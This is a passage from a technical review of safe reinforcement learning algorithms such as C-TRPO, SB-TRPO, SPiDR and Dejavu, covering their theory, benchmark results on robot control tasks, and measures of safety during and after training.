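The experiments compared FCPO with CPO, FOCOPS, PID Lagrangian and P3O on eight tasks, with 10 million steps of training and a cost limit of 25. FCPO had the highest return on all eight. Its return on Swimmer was 147, and no other method got above 45. It stayed within the limit on six tasks but broke it on PointGoal and CarGoal, where its average costs of 29.8 and 31.4 were the highest of the five methods. Changing $\sigma$ from 5 to 40 had little effect on most tasks, as one would expect if $\nu$ seldom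 reaches its ceiling.

Sun and colleagues trained with a single random seed and evaluated the resulting policies with ten others, so these final figures don't show how much the outcome varies between training runs. At least one entry also looks like a copying error, because CPO and P3O have identical returns, costs and standard deviations on CarCircle. FCPO was designed to bring an infeasible starting policy within the limit quickly, but final scores don't measure how quickly it does so.

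### Building the limit into the trust region

C-TRPO (Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization), the method that Milosevic and colleagues propose, deals directly with the constraint that takes effect too late. It changes how the algorithm measures the distance between two policies, so that a policy close to the cost limit counts as far away. The new divergence is

$$D_C=D_{KL}+\beta D_\phi,$$

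where $D_{KL}$ is the usual average KL divergence, $D_\phi$ depends only on cost and $\beta$ sets its influence. Write $m$ for the current policy's margin below the limit and $m'$ for the new policy's. With the function that Milosevic and colleagues used in their experiments, $\phi(x)=x\log x$, the cost term is

$$D_\phi=m\log\frac{m}{m'}-m+m'.$$

The added term is zero if the margin doesn't change and grows without bound as the new margin $m'$ approaches zero. If the current margin is 10, the term is 1.9 for a new margin of 5, 14 for a new margin of 1 and 36 for a new margin of 0.1. A trust region of any finite size therefore contains only policies within the limit.

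The algorithm can't calculate this exactly, because it doesn't know the new policy's cost. It substitutes the cost surrogate's prediction and also swaps the roles of the two policies, which gives

$$\bar D_\phi=m'\log\frac{m'}{m}-m'+m.$$

With $\phi(x)=x\log x$, the swap makes $\bar D_\phi$ finite at the limit, where it equals $m$. The algorithm then treats only policies predicted to be over the limit as infinitely far away. If $\beta=1$ and the trust region is 0.01, a policy whose margin is below 0.01 can therefore move right up to the limit. Choosing $\phi(x)=-\log x$ would keep $\bar D_\phi$ infinite at the limit, but $x\log x$ performed better in the experiments.

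For small changes the two versions agree, and the update only uses this small-change approximation. It replaces TRPO's matrix $H$ with

$$H+\frac{\beta}{m}\,bb^{\top}$$

and then computes an ordinary TRPO step, with no multiplier for the cost limit. As the margin shrinks, the added term grows and changes in cost use up more of the trust region. Applied to the two-parameter example, with $\beta=1$, this gives:

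| Margin | CPO: change in cost | CPO: change in reward | C-TRPO: change in cost | C-TRPO: change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.126 | +0.316 | +0.037 | +0.183 |
| 0.05 | +0.050 | +0.232 | +0.012 | +0.154 |

C-TRPO slows down well before the limit and leaves part of the margin unused, so each update brings smaller gains. The best feasible policy stays the same because the method changes how it measures the distance between policies, not the objective.

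Estimation errors can still push a policy over the limit. C-TRPO then takes the same recovery steps as CPO, but continues until cost falls to a set fraction of the limit, which was 80% in the experiments. With a limit of 25, recovery starts above 25 and ends at 20. Engineers call this use of two thresholds *hysteresis*. Without it, a policy that starts over the limit can get stuck at the boundary, probably because the added term in the matrix penalises any change in cost, including a reduction, and the penalty is greatest when the margin is tiny.

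Milosevic and colleagues proved that a policy that starts within the limit stays within it, and that its return approaches that of the best policy within the limit. The theorem applies to exact updates in continuous time, meaning infinitely small steps taken with perfect knowledge of every cost. It also assumes finitely many states and actions, and a policy that can represent any choice of probabilities. For actual updates, they give a worst-case bound of the same form as CPO's, but with a smaller trust region. If the cost term uses half of the trust region's allowance, the worst-case excess over the limit falls by 29%, which isn't enough to make CPO's very loose guarantee useful.

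### How C-TRPO performed

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with 10 million steps and five runs for each method. Four tasks rewarded running under a speed limit, and the other four involved steering a robot. Measured by the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, C-TRPO finished within the limit but CPO did not. C-TRPO's return was close to that of the best methods, and its cost regret was clearly lower than that of the others with high returns. P3O had even lower regret, but also a lower return. TRPO-Lagrangian also finished within the limit, but broke it much more during training.

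The results for individual tasks are less even:

| Task | Return: CPO | C-TRPO | P3O | Cost regret: CPO | C-TRPO | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,107 | 3,099 | 3,123 | 1,324 | 244 | 11 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 2,824 | 2,834 | 3,020 | 1,142 | 105 | 228 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 1,696 | 1,669 | 1,634 | 3,568 | 1,056 | 14 |
| Humanoid, speed limit | 5,570 | 5,513 | 5,492 | 117 | 186 | 0 |
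| RacecarCircle | 29.8 | 30.3 | 0.9 | 2,247 | 1,466 | 1,368 |
| PointGoal | 20.4 | 20.9 | 5.7 | 2,532 | 2,460 | 1,215 |
| PointPush | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2,701 | 2,626 | 832 |
| CarButton | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 6,067 | 6,300 | 12,134 |

C-TRPO's regret was at least 70% lower than CPO's on three of the speed-limit tasks and about a third lower on RacecarCircle, with almost no loss of return. On the other four tasks, its regret was about the same as CPO's or higher. Its final cost was between 27 and 37 on PointPush, PointGoal and CarButton, so it finished within the limit overall but not on every task. P3O had a much lower return on PointGoal and RacecarCircle, but on the speed-limit tasks its return was about the same as C-TRPO's and it usually broke the limit far less.

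Belouadah and colleagues later ran C-TRPO on nine tasks and found a similar pattern. C-TRPO finished within the limit on all five speed-limit tasks and on PointGoal, but exceeded it on the other three steering tasks.

Milosevic and colleagues ran both CPO and C-TRPO with and without hysteresis to separate its effect from that of the new trust region. Hysteresis made both algorithms safer but slightly lowered C-TRPO's return. C-TRPO without hysteresis still had lower regret than CPO with it, so the new trust region helps on its own. Adding hysteresis is still an easy improvement for anyone who already uses CPO. In a separate test on the ant, adding random noise to the cost value estimates raised C-TRPO's regret, so the new trust region doesn't remove the other cause of CPO's swings.

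### Putting the early warning in the objective

A designer can also discourage a policy from approaching the limit by changing its objective. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a logarithmic barrier from the reward objective. The barrier acts like a cost weight of $1/(\tau m)$ when the margin below the limit is $m$, up to a maximum of $\tau$. With $\tau=10$, the weight is 0.1 at a margin of 1, 1 at a margin of 0.1 and 10 at a margin of 0.01 or less. The algorithm, Proactive CPO, also gives a small bonus near the limit for actions that reduce cost.

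Unlike C-TRPO's divergence, a barrier in the objective changes which policy is best, because it penalises cost even when the agent is safely within the limit. Yang and colleagues bound the resulting gap from the original optimum by $1/\tau$ for each constraint, plus a term for the bonus. A larger $\tau$ reduces the gap but makes the barrier start closer to the limit and rise more steeply.

On four speed-limit tasks, with six runs each, Proactive CPO finished within the limit every time and had the highest return of the five methods compared. On HalfCheetah, where the limit was 450, its average cost was 432 and its return was 3,747. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost was 515 and its return was 3,303, and its results varied far more from run to run. The comparison did not include CPO, P3O or C-TRPO, so it doesn't show whether a barrier in the objective works better than one in the trust region.

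Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend P3O's penalty below the limit, where it turns into a reward for staying safe. Their algorithm, IP3O, caps this reward so that the agent has little reason to stay very far below the limit. With a predicted excess of $x$, which is negative when the policy is within the limit, the penalty there is

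$$\eta\,\alpha\big(e^{x/\alpha}-1\big),$$

which never falls below $-\eta\alpha$. The incentive has a price in reward. Suppose $\eta$ is ten times the weight that would just hold the policy at the limit, and the reward from extra cost is roughly constant nearby. The agent then does best about $2.3\alpha$ below the limit, because that is where the slope of the penalty has fallen to a tenth of its value at the limit.

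### When the limit is zero

A cost limit of zero causes a different failure. A policy that picks actions at random nearly always has some chance of incurring a cost, so CPO may never find a feasible policy within its trust region. It then takes recovery steps indefinitely and never tries to raise reward. *SB-TRPO* points out that Lagrangian methods also have difficulty with a zero limit. Cost can't be negative, so $\nu$ can only increase, and the outcome depends heavily on its initial value.

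Recovery steps can also prevent CPO from reaching the best safe policy. In an example from *SB-TRPO*, the agent can enter a second state that offers a reward. One action there is safe and the other sometimes incurs a cost. The best policy always enters and then takes the safe action. But early in training the agent sometimes takes the unsafe action, so entering raises the expected cost. CPO's recovery steps reduce cost as fast as possible, and they never make entering more likely than it was under the initial policy. If that policy entered half of the time, CPO can never earn more than half of the best safe return.

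The proposed remedy, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation, requires each update to achieve only a share of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region, which leaves room to improve reward. In the example, the agent can learn to avoid the unsafe action without learning to stay out of the second state. For problems with finitely many states and actions, exact updates of this kind converge to the lowest possible cost and to the best reward among policies with that cost, provided the share is less than 100%.

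The practical algorithm mixes TRPO's step for reward with the recovery step for cost, in the proportion that just achieves the required cost reduction. With the gradients from the two-parameter example and a share of 75%, the mixture is $(-0.106, 0.008)$, which lowers predicted reward by 0.204. A full recovery step would lower it by 0.283, and the exact solution, $(-0.106, 0.094)$, would lower it by only 0.119. The mixture avoids some fragile calculations with $H$, but when reward and cost conflict as strongly as they do here, it loses much of the reward that the smaller share could have preserved.

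*SB-TRPO* tested the algorithm against ten others on seven tasks, including the hardest versions of Goal, Push and Circle. The ten others had a cost limit of zero, and every method had five runs of 20 million steps. The table shows the share of episodes with no cost, then the average return when unsafe episodes count as zero.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | C-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
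| CarCircle | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 97%, 0.54 | 86%, 7.5 |
| PointGoal | 68%, 1.6 | 86%, −1.3 | 88%, −2.2 | 47%, 1.3 |
| CarGoal | 66%, 1.4 | 82%, −0.73 | 89%, −1.9 | 45%, 1.2 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 100%, 860 | 100%, 880 | 100%, 4.2 | 58%, 510 |

CPO and C-TRPO were safer than SB-TRPO on the two Goal tasks, but their returns were negative, so their policies were useless for the task. SB-TRPO earned a positive return on all seven tasks. It was still unsafe in about a third of PointGoal episodes, which would be unacceptable if each violation were a serious accident. *SB-TRPO* recommends adding further safeguards before deployment. The paper also assumes that training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting, and the method doesn't try to prevent violations during training.

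The update directions support this explanation of the low returns. On CarCircle, most of SB-TRPO's updates were at 60 to 70 degrees to the reward gradient, so they tended to raise reward. CPO's and C-TRPO's updates were mostly at around 90 degrees or more, so they left reward unchanged or lowered it.

Relaxing the competing methods' limit to 15 was not a good alternative. It made them much less safe on the easier tasks without substantially raising reward, and on the harder tasks it raised reward modestly but made them clearly less safe.

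### Matching the repair to the symptom

Most of these comparisons gave every method the same 10 million steps, or 20 million in *SB-TRPO*. They show how much reward each repair gives up, but not whether it would reach a given standard of safety with less data.

| Symptom | Repair | Price | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO's cost keeps crossing the limit | C-TRPO, or hysteresis added to CPO | Smaller steps near the limit, but little return lost | Milosevic and colleagues: much lower regret on 4 of 8 tasks, little or no gain on the rest |
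| Cost overshoots because the penalty weight lags | PID Lagrangian | Very low return on some steering tasks | Belouadah and colleagues: faster recovery than PPO-Lagrangian on 7 of 9 tasks |
| Cost stays over the limit for many updates | CSPO | One more setting to choose for each type of task | Belouadah and colleagues: fastest recovery on 6 of 9 tasks, within the limit on all 9 |
| Training starts over the limit | FCPO | Highest cost of five methods on both Goal tasks | Sun and colleagues: within the limit on 6 of 8 tasks, from one training seed |
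| The policy reaches the limit without slowing down | Proactive CPO | A best policy that lies slightly below the limit | Yang and colleagues: within the limit on 4 speed-limit tasks, without CPO or C-TRPO for comparison |
| Too many violations during training, whatever the reward | P3O | Most of the return on some steering tasks, little on speed-limit tasks | Milosevic and colleagues: lower regret than C-TRPO on 6 of 8 tasks |
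| Endless recovery steps and almost no reward under a zero limit | SB-TRPO | Fewer cost-free episodes than CPO on the Goal tasks | *SB-TRPO*: positive return on all 7 tasks, with 66% to 100% of episodes free of cost |

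## Reducing the data and the unsafe actions needed

Changing the update can bring cost back under the limit sooner, but most of the methods tested for this still trained on 10 or 20 million environment steps. To learn from fewer steps, or with fewer accidents, an agent must get some of its information from sources other than new trials. It can reuse its own past experience, predict outcomes with a learned model, check actions before taking them, start from data that is already safe, or practise in a simulator. Any of these sources can be wrong, and the errors usually affect the cost estimate.

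### Reusing past experience

CPO discards each batch after one update. Kim and Oh (2023), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, adapted their earlier algorithm TRC to learn from older batches as well. A replay buffer stores each step along with the probability that the policy of the time gave to the action. If $\mu$ stands for the past policies that filled the buffer, the cost surrogate becomes

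$$L_C(\pi')=J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu,\,a\sim\mu}\left[\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\,A_C^\pi(s,a)\right].$$

Only the first term, the current policy's cost return, still needs fresh data. The ratio corrects for the old actions, as in CPO, but nothing corrects for the old states. The worst-case error grows with the product of two distances, one from the current policy to the new one and the other from the buffer's policies to the new one. In CPO these are the same small distance, but with a buffer the second can be much larger.

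To limit this bias, the trust region shrinks as the current policy moves away from the buffer. An update has to satisfy

$$D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi')+\sqrt{D_{KL}(\mu\|\pi)\,D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi')}\le\delta.$$

If the current policy matches the buffer, the second term is zero and the update can use the whole trust region. If the policy's divergence from the buffer equals $\delta$, the longest step is about 62% of the full length. It falls to about 29% when the divergence is ten times $\delta$ and about 10% when it is a hundred times $\delta$.

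On Safety Gym's Goal task with the Point and Car robots, Kim and Oh updated the policy after every 1,000 new steps, using 5,000 steps drawn from a buffer of 50,000. Each recorded step therefore contributed to about five updates. Ray and colleagues' version of CPO collected 30,000 steps for each update. The comparison slightly overstates the new method's advantage, because its $\delta$ of 0.001 is a tenth of the value used in 2017, which makes each policy update about a third as large.

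With five training runs per task, off-policy TRC and a variant that limits average cost, OffCPO, had the fewest violations in total and the best scores on every task. The score was the total reward divided by one plus the number of violations. The results are learning curves, so they don't give a single figure for the data saved. When Kim and Oh fed old data to ordinary TRC as if it were fresh, violations rose, which suggests that the new surrogates helped limit violations.

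They also varied how much old data each update used on the PointGoal task:

| Steps drawn from the buffer per update | Reward | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 17.1 | 85,211 |
| 5,000 | 14.6 | 45,238 |
| 10,000 | 14.6 | 27,951 |

Sampling more old steps cut violations by two thirds but also reduced the reward by about 15%. It needed more computation but no more environment steps.

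Some of the earlier difficulties remain. Off-policy TRC estimates the current policy's cost from 1,000 fresh steps, which is a single Safety Gym episode. It also keeps TRC's assumption that episode costs follow a normal distribution. Reusing old data assumes that the environment hasn't changed. If a robot's joint has worn since it recorded the data, the data no longer matches the robot exactly.

### Predicting outcomes with a learned model

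A learned model can supplement the real steps in a replay buffer by predicting what would happen if the current policy acted from a recorded state. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) combines CPO with such a model. Several neural networks learn to predict the next state and the reward. The policy then acts for a short stretch inside the model, starting from states in the buffer, and CPO computes its update from a mixture of predicted and real steps. The algorithm calculates the cost from the predicted state instead of learning to predict it, so the designer has to supply a formula for it.

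Model error threatens the constraint because CPO relies on an accurate prediction of cost. Write $e_\pi$ for the largest total variation between the new and current policies in any state, and $e_m$ for the largest total variation between the model's prediction of the next state and the truth. The worst-case error in the predicted change of cost is proportional to

$$e_\pi e_m+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\big(e_\pi^2+2e_\pi e_m\big).$$

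The term with $e_\pi^2$ is the kind of error that CPO already has. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the policy changes by 0.07, the expression is 0.49 with a perfect model and 1.18 with a model error of only 0.05. If the policy doesn't change, the expression is zero however bad the model is, because the current policy's cost has already been measured in real episodes.

Errors also build up over a predicted run. If the model underestimates an ant's outward drift by one centimetre per step, after 50 steps the real ant would be half a metre further out than predicted. The model could then place the ant inside the safe strip, and count the step as safe, when the real ant would be outside.

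The algorithm, CMBPO, estimates its error from how much the networks disagree. It ends a predicted run once the accumulated disagreement reaches a limit, and it adds real steps to the batch until the average disagreement is acceptable. If the predictions disagree twice as much as allowed, at least half the batch has to be real. In tests, adjusting the length of the runs helped more than adjusting the mix of real and predicted steps. The method can still miss an error that all the networks share, which is possible because they learn from the same data.

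Zanger and colleagues report that CMBPO matched the performance of methods without a model using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also added up the cost each method incurred before it produced a policy that met the limit and earned a set return. These totals are in thousands:

| Task | CMBPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, keeping away from walls | 18 | 527 | 422 | 385 |
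| HalfCheetah, keeping away from a moving object | 58 | 100 | 515 | 223 |
| Ant, Circle | 107 | 2,395 | 1,548 | 1,576 |

On the Circle task, CMBPO incurred about 1/22 of the cost that CPO did. Most of this saving seems to come from the shorter training, since CMBPO kept to the cost limit slightly less well than the other constrained methods during training. The evidence is thin, with four runs for CMBPO and two for each of the others. In preliminary tests on Safety Gym, CMBPO did poorly. Zanger and colleagues attribute this to observations that leave out part of the robot's situation, and to strong correlations between state variables, which their networks predicted separately.

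### Using the model to choose what to try

CMBPO uses its model mainly to save data. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) also uses a model to decide which policies are safe enough to run. It keeps a set of models that are plausible given the data so far, and allows a policy only if every model predicts a cost within the limit. If three models predict costs of 12, 18 and 27 and the limit is 25, ActSafe rejects the policy because one prediction exceeds the limit, even though the average is only 19.

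In its first phase, ActSafe ignores the task's reward and runs the allowed policy that should lead to the states where the models' predictions are least certain. The new data brings those predictions closer together, so more policies are allowed. If the predictions for the rejected policy narrow to 17, 18 and 20, the agent can use it. In the second phase, ActSafe pursues reward using the policies allowed by then. An agent that pursued reward from the start might never collect the data needed to show that a better policy is safe.

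ActSafe proves that, with high probability, every policy its algorithm runs has an expected cost within the limit. The proof assumes an initial set of policies known to be safe, smooth dynamics and costs, and a model whose uncertainty estimates contain the true dynamics. The bound on the number of exploratory episodes grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

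The first experiments followed the theory closely and used two small tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any cost, while a version that relied on the average prediction did incur cost. ActSafe's caution also meant that it ended with less reward than that version.

For Safety Gym tasks with camera images, ActSafe uses several neural networks instead of the statistical model. A network with random parameters cannot predict which actions are dangerous, so As and colleagues gave every method a warm-up of 200,000 steps, less than 5% of the data, in which safety did not count. After the warm-up, ActSafe exceeded the safety limit much less than CPO and two other model-based methods, though it earned slightly less reward than one of them, LAMBDA. A real robot acting 20 times a second would need almost three hours for the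 warm-up, and somebody would have to keep it from doing damage. SOOPER, the later method that learned on a real race car, avoids this warm-up by starting with a known safe policy that can take over during an episode.

### Checking each action before taking it

The methods so far choose between whole policies, whereas a filter checks single actions and can stop a dangerous one that the policy proposes. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) filters actions using a neural network called a *safety critic*, which estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to a catastrophic failure, such as a walking robot falling over. Before each step, the agent draws 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none falls below the risk threshold.

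This works only if the policy sometimes samples a safe action. If 10% of its samples are safe, the chance that all 100 are unsafe is about 1 in 38,000. If only 1% are safe, the chance is 37%.

Training makes the critic pessimistic by raising its risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowering them for actions already in the data. Unfamiliar actions therefore look more dangerous. The policy update uses the same critic, and in theory its pessimism can offset the worst-case excess in CPO's guarantee, but it must be large. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\delta=0.01$, the critic would have to overstate the average cost advantage by 14 times $\epsilon_C$, the largest average cost advantage in any state.

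Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it, with four runs each. It reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods and earned similar or higher rewards. CPO's failure rate also fell to nearly zero, but took longer.

Training the critic requires a signal when a failure happens, and therefore some failures, but not a safe starting policy or a formula for cost. Even with the permitted failure rate set to zero, the agents failed quite often early on because the critic was still inaccurate. The average number of failures per episode dropped below the permitted level after about 500 episodes.

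Zhang and colleagues included two other filters in their toolkit for self-driving cars. *Safety Layer* assumes that the next step's cost changes linearly with the action, and replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one that meets the limit. Suppose the cost is now 0.1, each unit of action adds 0.5 and the limit is 0.2. If the policy proposes an action of 0.6, the filter changes it to 0.2. Because the filter predicts only one step ahead, it may brake too late. *Recovery RL* estimates risk further ahead and, when that risk is too high, hands control to a second policy trained only to reduce it.

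In the toolkit, neither filter prevents accidents during the first fifth of training. Both learn during that time without affecting the agent's actions, because early corrections would be meaningless.

A filter also complicates the trust-region update. If it rejects half of the policy's choices in some state, the agent takes each remaining action with twice its probability under the policy, and the ratios in the surrogate are wrong unless the algorithm corrects for this.

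### Learning from safe data

*Offline* reinforcement learning trains a policy entirely from a fixed set of recordings, so it needs no new steps and the agent can't cause any new accidents while it learns. But if the learned value of an action is too high and the recordings don't contain that action, the agent can't correct the estimate by trying it. Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour or assign low values to unfamiliar actions.

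These precautions make the value estimates more reliable, but they don't make the policy safe. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) point out in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* that the recordings may include unsafe behaviour, and that standard offline methods don't constrain the learned policy to avoid unsafe states.

Safe-Support Q-Learning has the stricter aim of learning without visiting any unsafe states. Someone has to provide either a controller that stays within a known set of safe states or recordings that never leave it. The controller doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the algorithm to discover which ones work better. People can write such a controller by hand for a simple task, while for a harder one the algorithm can train a network to imitate an existing controller or the recorded actions.

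The algorithm learns action-values $Q$ from this safe experience. It then computes a new policy from

$$\pi(a|s)\;\propto\;\tilde\pi_b(a|s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tilde\pi_b$ is a slightly randomised copy of the safe controller and $\tau$ sets how strongly the policy sticks to it. The formula has the same form as the one in FOCOPS, but there the reference is the current policy, which moves with every update. Here the reference stays fixed, so the learned policy can't drift away from it a little at a time.

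The protection depends on $\tau$. Suppose the controller always avoids one of two actions, and the randomised copy gives that action a probability of 1%. The agent has never tried it, and the network wrongly values it 2 points above the safe action. The new policy then picks the avoided action 7% of the time with $\tau=1$ and 99.6% of the time with $\tau=0.2$. The randomised copy never collects data, so training stays as safe as the original controller, but the finished policy may be less safe.

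Lim and colleagues tested the method on two small tasks, crossing a frozen lake on a four-by-four grid and balancing a pole on a cart, with five runs each. On the lake, it outperformed the controller it learned from and learned faster than ordinary Q-learning. On the pole task, it recovered the best policy from an imperfect controller when the actions were discrete, but became too cautious and earned low returns when it had to estimate a continuous controller from recordings. These tests show that an agent can improve on a safe controller without exploring unsafe states. They provide little evidence about robots with many joints, for which a suitable controller or a complete description of the safe states would be much harder to provide.

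### Practising in a simulator

In a simulator, unsafe actions harm nobody and steps take very little time. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) could run 200 million training steps in under an hour on one graphics card, which would take almost four months on a real robot taking 20 actions a second. The learning algorithm still needs as many steps as before, and fast simulation makes it easy to use more. Simulation reduces the data and unsafe actions needed on the real machine only when the policy can move there without much further training.

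Any error in the simulator then becomes an error in the constraint. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the simulator's mistakes about the next state change the expected future cost by 0.1 on average. The real cost return may exceed the simulated one by up to 9.9.

The usual remedy is *domain randomisation*, which trains the policy on many versions of the simulator with different settings for quantities such as friction and mass. But if the constraint applies to the average cost over these versions, a policy can satisfy it and still be dangerous in one of them. Suppose a policy has a cost of 0 in nine versions and 100 in the tenth. Its average cost is 10, which is within a limit of 25. If the real robot resembles the tenth version, the policy will incur four times the permitted cost.

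SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost wherever the versions disagree:

$$\tilde C(s,a)=C(s,a)+w\,v(s,a).$$

Here $v$ is the sum of the variances of the predicted next state across the versions, and the designer chooses the weight $w$. The policy learns to avoid situations where a small difference in friction, for example, would decide whether the robot stays upright.

As and colleagues trained policies only in simulation and ran them on two real machines, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. They tested each policy in five trials on the car and ten on the Go1. Domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines, while SPiDR met it on both. On the Go1, a third method, RAMU, which is designed for uncertain dynamics, followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. SPiDR completed every trial without falling. As and colleagues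 used RAMU's default settings, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

Caution didn't reduce SPiDR's reward much on the Go1. On the car, SPiDR did better than domain randomisation, whose faster policies often overshot the target.

SPiDR's guarantee assumes that the real system is close enough to the simulated versions for differences between those versions' predictions to reveal the danger. If every version leaves out the same effect, their predictions can match and still be wrong. In a test on a simulated race car whose training simulator left out some of the relevant physics, SPiDR was the only method that kept within the limit, so it can tolerate some unmodelled effects, but there is no way to tell how many from the simulator alone.

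### Testing a simulated policy on real recordings

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) introduces Dejavu, a method that does not assume the simulator is accurate. Dejavu keeps a policy already known to be safe running on the real system and records its episodes. It trains a candidate policy in simulation, then uses the recordings to estimate the cost the candidate would incur on the real system. The candidate replaces the old policy only if it passes this test.

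The estimate uses importance sampling because the approximation CPO uses to avoid it isn't reliable enough for this test. Training penalises candidate policies for moving away from the safe policy, which keeps the product of probability ratios from varying too much.

The test works like a gambler who starts with one coin and bets in each episode that the candidate's cost is below the limit. If the cost is at or above the limit, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler has at most a 2% chance of ever reaching 50 coins. The candidate passes if the gambler reaches 50 coins, so a candidate that should fail has at most a 2% chance of passing. This bound holds however often someone checks the total, so the agent can stop collecting data as soon as the gambler has 50 coins.

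All the tests share one fixed risk budget. When a candidate passes a test, that test's share of the budget can be reused for the next one, so the tests don't have to become ever stricter as long as candidates keep passing. In the experiments, the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy was at most 10%, including 2.5% for the possibility that the first policy was unsafe.

A poor simulator produces candidates that fail the test or pass only narrowly, so more data is needed, but the guarantee still holds. When variation in the weighted cost between episodes is the main difficulty, the number of episodes needed grows with $\sigma^2/s^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that cost and $s$ is the margin between the candidate's estimated cost and the limit. Halving the margin then requires about four times as many episodes.

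Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with three other methods on three tasks, with 20 runs each. The training simulators were deliberately too optimistic, and a second simulator stood in for the real system. Dejavu kept to its overall risk limit on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other two safe methods, SPiDR and an older testing method that barely improved its policy. CPO, which trained directly on the second simulator, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit.

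Dejavu could use up to 10 million "real" steps on two of the tasks, as many as researchers often give CPO, whereas SPiDR used none. Dejavu therefore reduces unsafe deployments without saving much data. Tangri and Calliess name its need for data as its main limitation.

The guarantee also needs the product of ratios to stay below a known maximum. The algorithm cuts off larger products, which can make a candidate look safer than it is. After this cut, the products should average 1, so a lower average is a sign that the candidate may be less safe than it looks.

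### What replaces the unsafe trials

Methods that avoid unsafe trials depend on prior knowledge: a controller that is actually safe, recordings in which every danger is labelled, or a set of simulators that covers the real machine. This is often a good trade, since a team may already have a cautious controller that has run for years, and a crash could destroy the team's only robot.

But mistakes in this knowledge are harder to discover than mistakes in an ordinary cost estimate. When CPO underestimates the cost of an action and the agent takes it, the accident shows up in the next batch of data. An agent that wrongly avoids a safe region collects no data there, so it may go on avoiding the region and never earn the reward it offers. If a region assumed to be safe is dangerous, the first sign may be an accident.

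Dejavu compensates for an inaccurate simulator by using more data, but it still relies on a safe starting policy and on a real system that doesn't change. If a robot's brakes wear down after its policy has passed the test, the old recordings no longer describe the robot, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

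## Testing whether the training and the trained policy were safe

A final policy can be safe even if training wasn't, and vice versa. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared four constrained methods on a task where a simulated humanoid has to run under a speed limit. All four finished within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) found the reverse with CPO on PointGoal, where the cost limit was 25. Cost averaged about 10 per episode over all of training, but the final policies averaged 42.6.

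When a policy is trained on a real machine, safety matters both during training and afterwards, because an accident in the first hour does harm even if the final policy is safe.

### Four measures of safety

*Final cost* is the average cost per episode of the finished policy. Researchers estimate it from separate test episodes. Eckel and colleagues ran 10 for each policy on PointGoal, and Tomilin and colleagues ran 128. Even if all 128 episodes were free of accidents, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 2.3% of episodes, at 95% confidence.

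*Cost rate* is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of environment steps. With a limit of 25 per episode and episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of at most 0.025 means that the average training episode is within the limit. Ray and colleagues recommend this measure because it counts every unsafe step. *Cost regret* counts only cost above the limit, so it is zero both for an agent that incurs a cost of 24 per episode and for one that incurs 5. They acknowledge that a very long run can dilute a dangerous start, and that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

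Eckel and colleagues proposed a fourth measure, *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC), which looks at how long the agent stays in danger without a break. For each episode $i$ in a batch, take the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, $\ell_i$, and divide it by the length of the episode, $T_i$. Keep the highest value in the batch, and average over batches:

$$\text{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\Big[\max_i\frac{\ell_i}{T_i}\Big].$$

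Each of the three imaginary runs below has four policies, with one 1,000-step episode per policy and a cost limit of 25. All three runs have a cost rate of 0.02.

| Run | Cost of each episode | Longest unsafe stretch | Final cost | Cost regret | EMCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 1 step | 20 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Prolonged | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 steps | 20 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Swinging | 40, 0, 40, 0 | 1 step | 0 | 30 | 0.0005 |

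If the cost comes from a patch of hot ground and the robot acts 20 times a second, the robot in the second run stands on the patch for a full second in every episode, while the robot in the first run touches it only briefly. EMCC is the only measure that distinguishes these two runs. But by EMCC the swinging run is the safest of the three, even though two of its four policies are well over the limit. A long unsafe stretch also isn't always worse than separate unsafe steps. If each unsafe step is a collision with a person, 20 separate collisions may do more harm than one long contact.

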